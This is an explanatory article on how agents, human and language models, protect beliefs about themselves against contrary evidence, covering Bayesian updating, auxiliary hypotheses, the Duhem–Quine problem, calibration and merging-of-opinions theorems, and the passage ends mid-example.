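# Agents That Protect a Belief About Themselves From Contrary Evidence

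## What does it mean to protect a belief about oneself?

A self-hypothesis is a claim that an agent holds about its own nature, ability, reliability, past actions or present situation. Examples are "I am a good driver", "I am human" and, for a computer program without a clock, "it is still 2024". An agent protects such a belief when it responds to contrary evidence by giving up some other assumption instead. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied parts of this behavior under different names, and more recently AI researchers have looked for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the mathematics applies to beliefs about anything, but some of it matters only when the belief is about the agent itself.

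Suppose a weather forecaster believes "I am reliable". Each evening she reads a data feed from a network of instruments and forecasts whether it will rain the next day. One day she forecasts no rain, and it pours. She decides the feed must have sent bad readings. A week later she is wrong again and blames the feed again.

This may be reasonable. "I am reliable" implies "tomorrow's forecast will be right" only if she also assumes that the feed is sound, so she can't tell from a wrong forecast alone which of the two to doubt. Philosophers of science call the added assumption an auxiliary hypothesis. Gershman (2019), a psychologist, argues that people who resist disconfirmation in this way may be updating their beliefs rationally, and that the same move can lead to discoveries, as when astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed there was an unseen planet, and found Neptune. The move can also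 be an excuse. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts were more receptive to the idea that history had nearly gone the other way when it rescued one of their forecasts ("I was almost right"), although that idea is sometimes true.

### One update, with numbers

Telling the excuse from the sound inference takes a little probability theory. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability. The probability before some evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, a name that Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, calls confusing, since it sounds like the probability of the hypothesis. Bayes' rule connects them:

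P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Setting the feed aside, suppose the forecaster is either reliable (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). Her prior for "reliable" is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Then she misses. A reliable forecaster misses with probability 0.1 and a mediocre one with probability 0.4, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4, the odds drop to 1 to 1, and her posterior is 0.5. If she had been right, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.6, the odds 6 to 1, and the posterior about 0.86.

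Two more misses in a row would lower the odds that she is reliable to 1 to 16, a probability of just under 6%. If she still calls herself reliable after three straight misses, something other than the evidence is sustaining her belief.

### Four ways for a belief to stay put

Her confidence may just have started very high. With a prior of 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1, and each miss still divides them by four, so five straight misses bring them to slightly below even. A high prior delays the fall in confidence without changing how much each piece of evidence counts.

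A dogmatic belief has probability 1. An agent that is dogmatic about its own ability therefore gives probability zero to "I am mediocre", and no run of misses can raise it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies that zero by something. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, gives the example of a prior that is certain, before any observation, that all emeralds are green. Many Bayesians want to forbid such priors. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the requirement that no possible event get probability zero. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who spreads her confidence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. She doesn't seem pigheaded, but she gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair.

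Under an anti-inductive prior, seeing an outcome makes the same outcome less likely next time. Neth gives an example with two emeralds, each either green or blue, where the second has a 1/2 chance of being green before the first is seen. One prior favors matching pairs, so a green first emerald raises that chance to 2/3. Another gives all four sequences equal probability, so the chance stays at 1/2. The third is anti-inductive and favors mixed pairs, so the chance falls to 1/3. All three obey the laws of probability, and an anti-inductive prior can be correct. In *Inductive Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines drawing balls without replacement from an urn known to hold five red and five white. After three reds, the chance of another red is 2/7, so it would be a mistake to expect more red. A forecaster with such a prior about her own misses assumes there is a fixed number of them, so every bad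 day makes her more confident about the next.

A forecaster who blames her misses on the data feed is protecting a belief about herself in the proper sense. The misses do change her mind, but she revises an auxiliary hypothesis, that the feed is accurate, and keeps her belief that she forecasts well. How much of the blame each assumption should take depends on how probable each was beforehand.

After one or two misses, all four forecasters sound much the same to an observer. A longer record and a check of the feed by someone else reveal how they differ.

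| What keeps up "I am reliable" | A few misses | A very long run of misses | An outside check clears the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prior | Confidence slips slightly | Confidence collapses | Little changes |
| Dogmatic belief | No change | No change | No change; she finds something else to blame, or calls it luck |
| Anti-inductive prior | She expects the next forecast to do better | She expects it even more strongly | Little changes |
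| Protection by an auxiliary hypothesis | Trust in the feed slips | Trust in the feed collapses | Confidence falls, unless a new excuse turns up |

No finite record can distinguish a dogmatic belief from a high enough prior. Someone who starts at odds of 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 needs a hundred straight misses to get down to even odds. Complaints about the feed also settle little, because a dogmatic forecaster, who has to blame her misses on something other than herself, complains about it too. Her response to a check of the feed is more informative. A forecaster who hears that the feed was fine and then blames the clock, and after that the rain gauge, is behaving more and more like a dogmatist, whatever probability she would give if asked.

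### Why a predictable drift is a warning sign

Another test doesn't require knowing whether the forecaster is any good. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present belief (the martingale property).

Starting again from the prior of 0.8, she can work out both outcomes before tomorrow's result comes in. She expects to be right with probability 0.84 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6), which would raise her confidence to about 0.86, and wrong with probability 0.16, which would lower it to 0.5. Her average confidence after the result is therefore 0.84 × 0.857 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.80, equal to her prior. A likely small gain balances an unlikely large loss, which is why the Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses that name for the property. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive it from the law of total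 probability and point out that it holds however far ahead the agent looks, over one more observation or 100 billion.

Now suppose she takes the credit when she is right but blames the feed entirely when she is wrong. Her confidence still rises to 0.86 after a correct forecast, as before, but it stays at 0.8 after a miss. Her confidence tomorrow will then average about 0.85, so she can tell tonight that she will, on average, think better of herself tomorrow. If she already knows that, either she should be at 0.85 now or she is about to misread the evidence. If she used the same excuse honestly, her average confidence would not rise this way, because a feed that sends bad readings also makes some of her correct forecasts lucky, and she would have to take less credit for those.

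The average here is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. An onlooker who knows the truth can often predict a drift in those beliefs, and there is nothing wrong with such a drift. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show five slightly too often. If it is loaded, one roll will most likely lower her estimate to 9.6%, but one time in five it will raise it to 11.8%, so the average is just above 10%. Someone who knew the die was loaded would therefore expect Alice's estimate to move slightly toward the truth, though Alice can't expect this herself.

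Under standard Bayesian theory, a person is irrational if she can predict which way her own beliefs will drift. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that this is too strict, because predictable drift can be rational when evidence is hard to read. Suppose you have a moment to decide whether some letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, your confidence that there is one jumps to 100%. If you don't, you can't be sure whether there is no word or you missed it, so your confidence should drop only slightly. You can therefore predict before looking that your confidence will rise on average, yet looking is still sensible. Standard theory rules this out by assuming that a rational agent is always sure whether she has responded rationally. If Dorst is right, predictable drift is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that a person is irrational.

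A single update toward an agent's present view doesn't prove that the agent is protecting that view, since the evidence may have pointed that way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern of such updates across many questions put to language models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same martingale property, that a current belief should not predict the direction of the next update, to a model's successive answers.

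### Judge and judged

The arithmetic so far would be the same for "this thermometer is reliable" as for "I am reliable". A belief about oneself raises a further problem, because the agent has to weigh the evidence with the same faculty that the evidence is about.

Christensen (2021), in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, has a pilot, Amelia, who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where thin air impairs judgment and the victim often feels wonderful. Her arithmetic happens to be perfect. May she reason that the formula gives enough fuel, that she also got enough fuel, and that the altitude has therefore done her no harm? Christensen finds this blatantly irrational, since it relies on just the kind of reasoning that is in doubt. He proposes that an agent should judge her own reliability without using the train of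 thought that the evidence calls into question. But hand the same readings, the same formula and the same news about the altitude to somebody on the ground, and that person can be quite sure that Amelia has the fuel. (Other philosophers hold that Amelia may stay confident too.)

In some cases an agent cannot coherently accept evidence against itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes the anti-expert, a person who either believes some claim when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. Suppose our forecaster believes it will rain and knows that she believes it. If she also considered herself an anti-expert about rain, she would have to think that it won't rain, which contradicts her belief. If she doesn't believe it will rain, she would have to think that it will. Her colleagues can call her an anti-expert without contradiction. The philosophers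 Andy Egan and Adam Elga advise her to drop the belief about rain to escape the problem. The encyclopedia article objects that she has no reason to drop it unless she first gives some credence to the claim that she is an anti-expert.

An older paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), contains the result closest to our forecaster's case. It considers someone who, each evening, names a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, meaning a figure that the forecaster thinks the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Over many days, 80% of the temperatures exceed the medians. Anyone else would say that this person guesses low. But each median already took account of everything the forecaster knew that evening, including earlier misses. By the forecaster's own probabilities, then, each day's temperature had a 50% chance of exceeding the median, independent of earlier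 days, and the 80% was a very unlikely accident. A forecaster with a different prior might have raised the medians in response to the misses, but one who didn't, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must in Dawid's words "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence.

Dawid took this result as a problem for the theory that rational belief is coherent belief. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes the related complaint that theorems about Bayesians converging to the truth make "a certain sort of arrogance" compulsory. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the complaint fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that lets an agent add up probabilities over an infinite list of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* mention another way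 to avoid Dawid's result, which is to add a second layer of probabilities about how good the first layer is.

An agent also produces much of the evidence about itself. The forecaster can't change the weather, but she decides when to inspect the feed. If she inspects it only after a wrong forecast, she can use every fault she finds to excuse a failure, and she will never learn how often she was right despite bad readings. She may also decline the hard forecasts, in which case she could be right every time and learn little about her skill.

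### Language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this step. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of writing well. That collection ends at some date. He et al. give the example of a model whose training text ends in August 2024, which has no information about who won that year's US presidential election unless it has outside tools. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored higher more likely.

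A company that builds a product on a trained model usually writes a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's words and may give the model a name, a role and some rules. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached it. A model's persona is the character it presents in what it writes, whether that character comes from training or from instructions.

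A self-hypothesis can enter at any of these points. Pretraining may leave a model writing as if it were still the year its training data ends, and a system prompt may tell it that it is a human called Anna. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any updating the model does depends on the text in its context. That text includes its own earlier answers, so the model, like the forecaster, produced some of the evidence it is using.

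Whether a model has beliefs at all is a separate question. He et al. use the word loosely. They have a second model read the first one's output and score how confident it sounds, and they describe measuring any "internal belief" behind the output as an open research problem. In what follows, "the model believes" means that the model behaves as if it believes, unless an experiment has shown more.

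## How can a belief survive failed predictions under Bayes' rule?

When the forecaster blames a miss on her data feed, she is relying on a logical gap that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early 1900s. He argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis in isolation. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, he wrote, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman). In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to every belief a person has, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

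The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of science around this gap. He described a research program as having a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists change to preserve the core. He accepted such changes as long as they kept leading to new predictions and some of those came true. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped rescue Newton's theory by proposing Neptune, later tried to do so again by proposing another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

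Logic allowed both proposals. Probability theory can go further, because it can divide the blame.

### Dividing the blame

Let h be the core belief, "I am reliable", with probability 0.9, and let a be the auxiliary belief, "the data feed was sound", with probability 0.6. If both are true, the forecast will be right. The forecast turns out wrong, so they can't both be true. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing else from the miss. The forecaster then rules out one of the four true/false combinations of h and a, and scales up the probabilities of the other three until they add up to 1.

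| | Before the miss | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, feed sound | 0.54 | 0 |
| Reliable, feed bad | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Unreliable, feed sound | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Unreliable, feed bad | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Her confidence in herself falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and her confidence in the feed falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The philosopher Michael Strevens published the general formula in 2001. When h and a are independent, it is:

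P(h | not both) = P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a))

The numerator is the probability of "reliable, feed bad", the only remaining possibility in which h is true. The denominator is the total probability of all the remaining possibilities. If P(h) is 1, the formula leaves it at 1 no matter which predictions fail.

This calculation makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that her skill and the state of the feed are independent before the miss, and that "reliable" means she is never wrong when the feed is sound, which is stricter than the 90% in the earlier example. It also assumes that the miss is as likely if she is reliable and the feed is bad as if she is unreliable.

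Looser assumptions give different numbers. Suppose that with a sound feed a reliable forecaster is right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%, as before, but that with a bad feed both are right 50% of the time. One miss then lowers the probability that the forecaster is reliable from 0.9 to 0.84, and the probability that the feed was sound from 0.6 to 0.28. The miss still counts mostly against the feed, but the figure of 0.78 is only an illustration.

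The formula is simpler in odds. After a miss, "reliable" keeps only the part of its probability in which the feed was bad, while "unreliable" keeps all of its probability. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds on h by 1 − P(a), so blaming the auxiliary protects h more when the auxiliary was already doubtful. Had she been 95% sure of the feed, the same miss would have cut her odds from 9 to 0.45, a confidence of 31%.

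### How long can the excuses last?

Suppose each day's readings independently have a 0.6 chance of being sound, and she misses every day. Her odds of being reliable fall from 9 to 3.6, then 1.44, then 0.58, so after three misses she should think she is probably unreliable.

Her belief would survive better if a single excuse covered every miss. If the feed is either sound every day or bad every day, the first miss lowers her confidence to 0.78 and later misses don't lower it further, because the first already ruled out the possibility that she is reliable and the feed is sound. But other people can check an excuse that stays the same. Suppose the forecast also depends on a rain gauge, which she thinks is 95% likely to be accurate. A miss now lowers her confidence to 0.79. If a technician then finds that the feed was fine, only the gauge is left to blame, and because she was nearly sure the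 gauge was accurate, her confidence should drop to 0.31. If she blames the gauge as readily as she blamed the feed, she is giving it more blame than her earlier opinion of it allows.

Could she miss forever and go on believing in herself? Call the auxiliaries that she blames a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, all independent of h and of each other. After n misses her odds are:

prior odds × (1 − P(a₁)) × (1 − P(a₂)) × … × (1 − P(aₙ))

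These odds stay above some fixed positive number forever only if the probabilities P(a₁), P(a₂), … have a finite sum. To see why, note that 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). The product is therefore at most e^(−sum), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. In the other direction, a product of terms 1 − p is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the p's. If the sum is finite, there comes a day after which the remaining probabilities add up to less than a half, and from then on all the misses still to come can't do more than halve her odds. (No single auxiliary may have probability 1, or its failure would finish h at once.)

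Suppose she gives the feed a 0.6 chance of being sound on the first day, 0.3 on the second, 0.15 on the third, and keeps halving. These chances add up to 1.2, so over her whole career she expects 1.2 days on which her skill could show. Her confidence that she is reliable never falls below about 0.64, however many times she misses. But by the tenth day she gives the feed about one chance in 850 of being sound, so "I am reliable" implies almost nothing about whether the next day's forecast will be right.

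If her trust in the feed declines more slowly, her belief falls toward zero. Suppose the chance on each day is 0.6 divided by the number of the day, which gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit. Her belief is at about even odds after ten misses and at 6% after a thousand.

Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, argue that someone who keeps the core of a conspiracy theory and gives up less probable beliefs around it may be following Bayes' rule correctly. The fault, in their view, is that the believer's network of beliefs fails to become stable and well confirmed in the long run.

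### Why Newton's theory got off more lightly

The priors 0.9 and 0.6 also appear in an older Bayesian answer to Duhem, which the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) returns to the historical case used there. Astronomers knew that the moon was slowly speeding up in its orbit, and when Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this, they hailed the result as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the theory did not account for the observation after all. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

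Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis a prior of 0.6. He calculates that the failed prediction lowers the theory's probability only to 0.897, but the auxiliary's to about 0.003. With the same priors, Strevens's formula gives 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary.

The difference comes from the rival theories. In Strevens's formula, a failed prediction is unsurprising if the core is false. But nearly every serious rival to Newton's theory had as much difficulty explaining the moon's motion. Dorling estimates that only 2% of the rivals, weighted by how probable astronomers found them, would have predicted such an effect. Rejecting Newton's theory therefore explained very little unless tides also affected the motion, and if they did, there was no need to reject the theory.

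The two calculations can even differ on which hypothesis should lose more probability. If the priors are swapped, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, Dorling gets 0.56 for the theory and 0.067 for the auxiliary, while Strevens's formula gives 0.13 and 0.78. Dorling concludes that the most probable member of a refuted group does not generally lose the least probability. How well the alternatives explain the failure matters far more.

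He also thought this kind of protection was reasonable in many parts of physics but unreasonable in most of social science. For example, Marx predicted that workers under capitalism would get poorer, but they got richer. Plenty of plausible rival theories could easily explain this, so the failed prediction should have greatly reduced confidence in Marx's theory.

The forecaster is in the same position as Marx, because the rival belief "I am mediocre" predicts misses without any assumption about the feed. A belief in one's own ability usually has a simple rival like this, so it lacks the near-immunity that Newton's theory had.

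Strevens objected that the standard Bayesian solution, of which Dorling's is an example, begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem has no solution. He designed his own formula to isolate how much the probability of h falls because "h and a" turned out false. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks and makes the problem too easy. The formula gives the correct posterior only if the contrary observation is exactly as probable when h is true and a is false as it is when h is false. Dorling's moon example doesn't meet that condition, because on his numbers the observation is about 2.4 times as probable if Newton is right and the tides matter as it is if Newton is wrong. Strevens answered that Fitelson and Waterman had misinterpreted his central claim.

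If the formula describes only part of how a failed prediction changes a belief, it can be right about that part and still give a forecaster the wrong probability. She also has to ask how probable her misses would be if she were bad at forecasting. Gershman, who builds on Strevens, calls exceptions to the formula "probably rare", but Dorling's examples suggest that they are not rare in physics.

### When is an ad hoc excuse a good one?

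An ad hoc hypothesis is one introduced specifically to explain away a failure. Philosophers have long distrusted such hypotheses because enough of them can save any theory. Gershman treats an ad hoc hypothesis as an auxiliary with a low prior that makes the failure very likely, not as a separate kind of hypothesis. Whether it is a good one depends on these two probabilities. A Bayesian can rationally adopt it if its prior was high enough, relative to that of the core belief, for its success in explaining the failure to make up the difference. Since most excuses start out too improbable to consider, a theorist also can't keep inventing them indefinitely.

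Conspiracy theories often need a chain of extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. Someone who denies the Holocaust has to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they claim that those people emigrated, they must also claim that the immigration statistics are false and that someone had a reason to falsify them. Each added assumption can perfectly fit the fact it explains, but it makes the story as a whole less probable.

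Gershman also tries to explain why people find excuses so easily. The blame formula assumes that if the auxiliary is false, whatever replaces it will fit the failure, which isn't always true. A faulty feed explains why the forecaster missed the rain only if it reads too dry. To get the fit, he assumes that people expect only a few of the possible auxiliaries to be probable and that they expect causes to work nearly every time. There is some evidence for the second assumption. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A forecaster who thinks like this will look for something to blame after every miss, even though good forecasters are sometimes wrong when nothing is at fault.

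Some of Gershman's evidence concerns beliefs about oneself. The economists David Eil and Justin Rao had people estimate how they ranked among the participants in intelligence and in looks, then told them whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen participant. People updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but too little after bad news. The obvious explanation is that bad news hurts, and people who thought they were near the bottom would pay not to learn their rank. Gershman's alternative is that a person with a high opinion of herself may reasonably suspect that a bad mark came from a harsh judge. This explains the results for looks better than those for intelligence, where she would have to find fault with the test.

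He and his colleagues tested the idea with a game in which players chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. Some players were told that a generous tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. The tycoon would never leave rocks, so finding rocks in his game was solid evidence of a bad mine. Players did learn more from rocks in the tycoon's game than in the bandit's. But players leaned toward optimism overall, which the difference between the games doesn't explain.

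### Do people make up auxiliaries of their own?

The experimenters supplied the excuse in the mining game, but participants had to think of their own in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024). The first experiment, with 119 participants, reused a character sketch by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read that Tom W. was a tidy, self-centered student with little sympathy for other people, and that this description was based on tests of uncertain validity. They guessed what Tom went on to study, then learned that he was training to teach handicapped children and explained how this fitted with the sketch.

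Only 8% gave the easy answer, that the sketch of Tom was wrong. Three-quarters made up something new about him, such as that he'd had trouble growing up and wanted to help other children. The responses depended heavily on the story's subject. In a story about the physical world, 60% doubted the original report and 35% invented an auxiliary hypothesis. Across all three stories, 37% doubted the report and 52% invented an auxiliary hypothesis.

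A second experiment, with 29 people, used stories that contained two conflicting reports, with clues about how far to trust each source. In half of the cases one source was clearly weaker, so participants could resolve the conflict by dismissing its report. In the other half the two sources were equally credible or equally doubtful. Overall, participants invented auxiliaries 27% of the time. The rate was highest, at 38%, when a strong source contradicted an earlier report from a weak one, even though the weak report was easiest to dismiss in that case. That 38% represents only 11 answers, however, and the statistical analysis found no effect of credibility.

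So people readily invent auxiliaries without prompting, but it is harder to say whether they were wrong to do so. Unsympathetic teenagers do sometimes become teachers. Nobody measured how probable the participants would have found their explanations beforehand, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues call their results mainly descriptive. They speculate that people protect beliefs tied to their identity and care less about physical facts, which would explain the differences between the stories, but none of the stories was about the participants themselves.

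### A psychological immune system?

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, proposes that people have a "psychological immune system" that adjusts their beliefs to ward off serious threats to their sense of self. Evidence against a belief a person identifies with causes her discomfort, and she changes whatever beliefs will relieve it. Quine pictured human knowledge as a web with logic and mathematics near the center, where they are safest from revision. Mandelbaum puts "I am good, smart and competent" at the center instead. He writes that the average person would shrug if told that mathematicians have found worlds where arithmetic fails, but would probably argue if told that ethicists have found her extremely immoral.

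To support his account over the Bayesian one, Mandelbaum relies on cases where people accept evidence against a belief and end up believing it more strongly. Stubbornness alone wouldn't be enough, because both accounts predict it. His main example is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read a made-up article reporting that scholars had proved the New Testament a fraud, using letters in which its writers admitted knowing that Jesus was not the son of God. Believers who accepted the article became more convinced that Jesus was the son of God, while those who rejected it didn't change their minds.

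Mandelbaum argues that no choice of priors for h and a can produce this. A reader can blame a failed prediction on the auxiliary a rather than on h. She can also treat apparent counterevidence as support for h if her auxiliary is that someone faked it to mislead her. But then she has rejected the evidence, and these believers said they accepted it.

Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, doubts the finding itself. Only twelve believers in Batson's experiment accepted the article, all of them girls from one youth program in New Jersey, and nobody has properly replicated the experiment. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the same effect in a series of experiments on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 people, and didn't find it once. People may also report beliefs they don't quite hold. In studies of political opinion, partisans gave more moderate answers to factual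 questions when they could earn small sums for being right, which suggests some stubborn answers in other studies are shows of loyalty.

Wood and Porter's result seriously weakens the case against Bayes, which depended entirely on cases where belief rises after contrary evidence. It does less to weaken the idea that people protect their self-image, because Wood and Porter studied political facts. The experiment on intelligence and looks is more relevant to that idea, and people in it discounted bad news but did not become more confident because of it.

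Haydar offers an explanation in case the effect is real after all. Nobody can weigh all the evidence for every belief, so the mind samples it, favoring evidence that has been useful before. A lifelong believer can sincerely accept a new article and still consult mostly old evidence when asked about Jesus. Haydar grants that Bayesian updating itself could never raise a belief in this way, but in this explanation the problem arises earlier, when the mind selects which evidence to update on.

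But this reply keeps Bayesian updating as the core hypothesis and attributes the failure to an auxiliary one, a selection process that Haydar admits is poorly understood. Gershman raises the same worry about his own account, asking whether Bayesians are falling victim to their own Duhem–Quine thesis. He answers that researchers can measure a person's prior and likelihoods separately, and that Bayes' rule then allows only one posterior. Experiments of this kind typically find that people use both, but sometimes give too much weight to the prior and sometimes too much to the evidence. When Gershman wrote, nobody had systematically run such experiments on auxiliary hypotheses.

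## Which priors can evidence never correct?

The priors in the last two sections were convenient numbers, and another forecaster could have started with different ones. Bayesians often reply that the choice stops mattering given enough evidence. In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known theorem behind this reply. It gives a condition under which two people who watch the same events end up making the same forecasts. Statisticians call this convergence "merging of opinions".

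### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Suppose the forecaster and a colleague both follow her record, an endless sequence of right and wrong forecasts. Her prior P and his prior Q each give a probability to every event that the sequence could settle, such as "she is wrong tomorrow" or "in the long run she is right 70% of the time". His prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so she rules out nothing that he thinks possible. When the condition holds in both directions, they agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. They may still disagree widely about how probable those events are.

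Let dₙ be the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event A, once they have both seen n results:

dₙ = sup over A of |P(A | first n results) − Q(A | first n results)|

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability 1. The colleague is therefore certain that his predictions about all future events will converge with the forecaster's. For the forecaster to be certain of this too, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

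The proof tracks the probability of the results so far under Q divided by their probability under P. This ratio rises when the colleague predicted the latest result better and falls when the forecaster did. Absolute continuity guarantees that, with Q-probability 1, the ratio settles at a finite value above zero. New results would keep moving it if the two forecasts went on differing, so the forecasts must nearly coincide once it has settled.

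In the simplest case, a forecaster gives a 1% chance to her colleague's whole view being right. Her prior therefore gives any run of results at least a hundredth of the probability that his does, so his probability can never be more than 100 times hers. He can't outpredict her forever, because each time he predicts better than she does, she moves toward his view.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a skeptic and an optimist forecasting tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The skeptic initially gives heads an 11% chance, and the optimist gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. Their forecasts about the whole future remain further apart, though the distance between them, dₙ, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In other runs, their forecasts took longest to converge when the coin almost never landed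 heads, because the optimist had considered such a coin very unlikely.

The theorem doesn't cover the 65% coin. As with the exactly fair coin earlier, both people give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, and neither ever comes to believe in it. The zero prior does no harm here, because they gave some probability to every range of biases around 65%, and so their forecasts for the next toss still approach 65%.

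Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. When there are infinitely many possible sequences, every prior must give probability zero to a great many events, and no single prior is the standard that all the others have to match. Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. They can satisfy it when one gives an event a 99% chance and the other gives it 1%, but they violate it if one gives the event a one-in-a-million chance and the other gives it zero.

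### When the truth has probability zero

An agent that rules out the truth and everything near it must still divide its belief among the hypotheses that remain. In this example, each of the forecaster's predictions has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. As before, she considers only two possibilities, that she is right 90% of the time (reliable) or 60% (mediocre), and starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the first. In fact she is right 80% of the time.

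Each right forecast multiplies her odds in favor of the 90% figure over the 60% figure by 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 1/4. After 100 forecasts, 80 of them right, the odds are 4 × 1.5⁸⁰ × (1/4)²⁰, or about 445 to 1, so she is 99.8% sure that she is right 90% of the time. If only 75 had been right, she would have been about 95% sure of the 60% figure instead. In the long run, the evidence favors the 90% figure only if her true rate is above about 77.4%.

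Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. In this example the set contains whichever hypothesis has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how much worse than the truth it predicts on average. For a true rate q and a hypothesis p, the divergence is:

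q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When q is 0.8, this gives 0.044 for "reliable" and 0.092 for "mediocre", so the agent's belief converges on "reliable", which has the smaller value. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much larger families of hypotheses. Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics, applies the idea to agents whose actions affect their data.

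Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle at all. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds on 75% and each tail divides them by three, so an observer who starts at even odds reaches 59,049 to 1 when heads lead by ten. With a fair coin, that lead always disappears eventually and tails later lead by ten, so the observer keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

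The forecaster who got 80 out of 100 right can't tell from her posterior that anything is wrong, because it only compares her two hypotheses with each other. She would have to work out separately how often a reliable forecaster does this badly, which is about once in 500 sets of 100 forecasts.

### Agreeing on the record but not on what it means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that in standard models of learning, people who see a frequency that their model rules out attribute it to chance, however large the sample. They find this troubling, and study what happens if people are slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence.

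In their main example, adapted here to the forecaster, two colleagues want to know whether she is skilled. The first starts with a probability of 1/3 that she is, and the second starts with 2/3. The first expects her to be right almost exactly 70% of the time if she is skilled and 30% if she isn't. The second expects 71% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny chance that her record has nothing to do with skill, in which case it could show any percentage.

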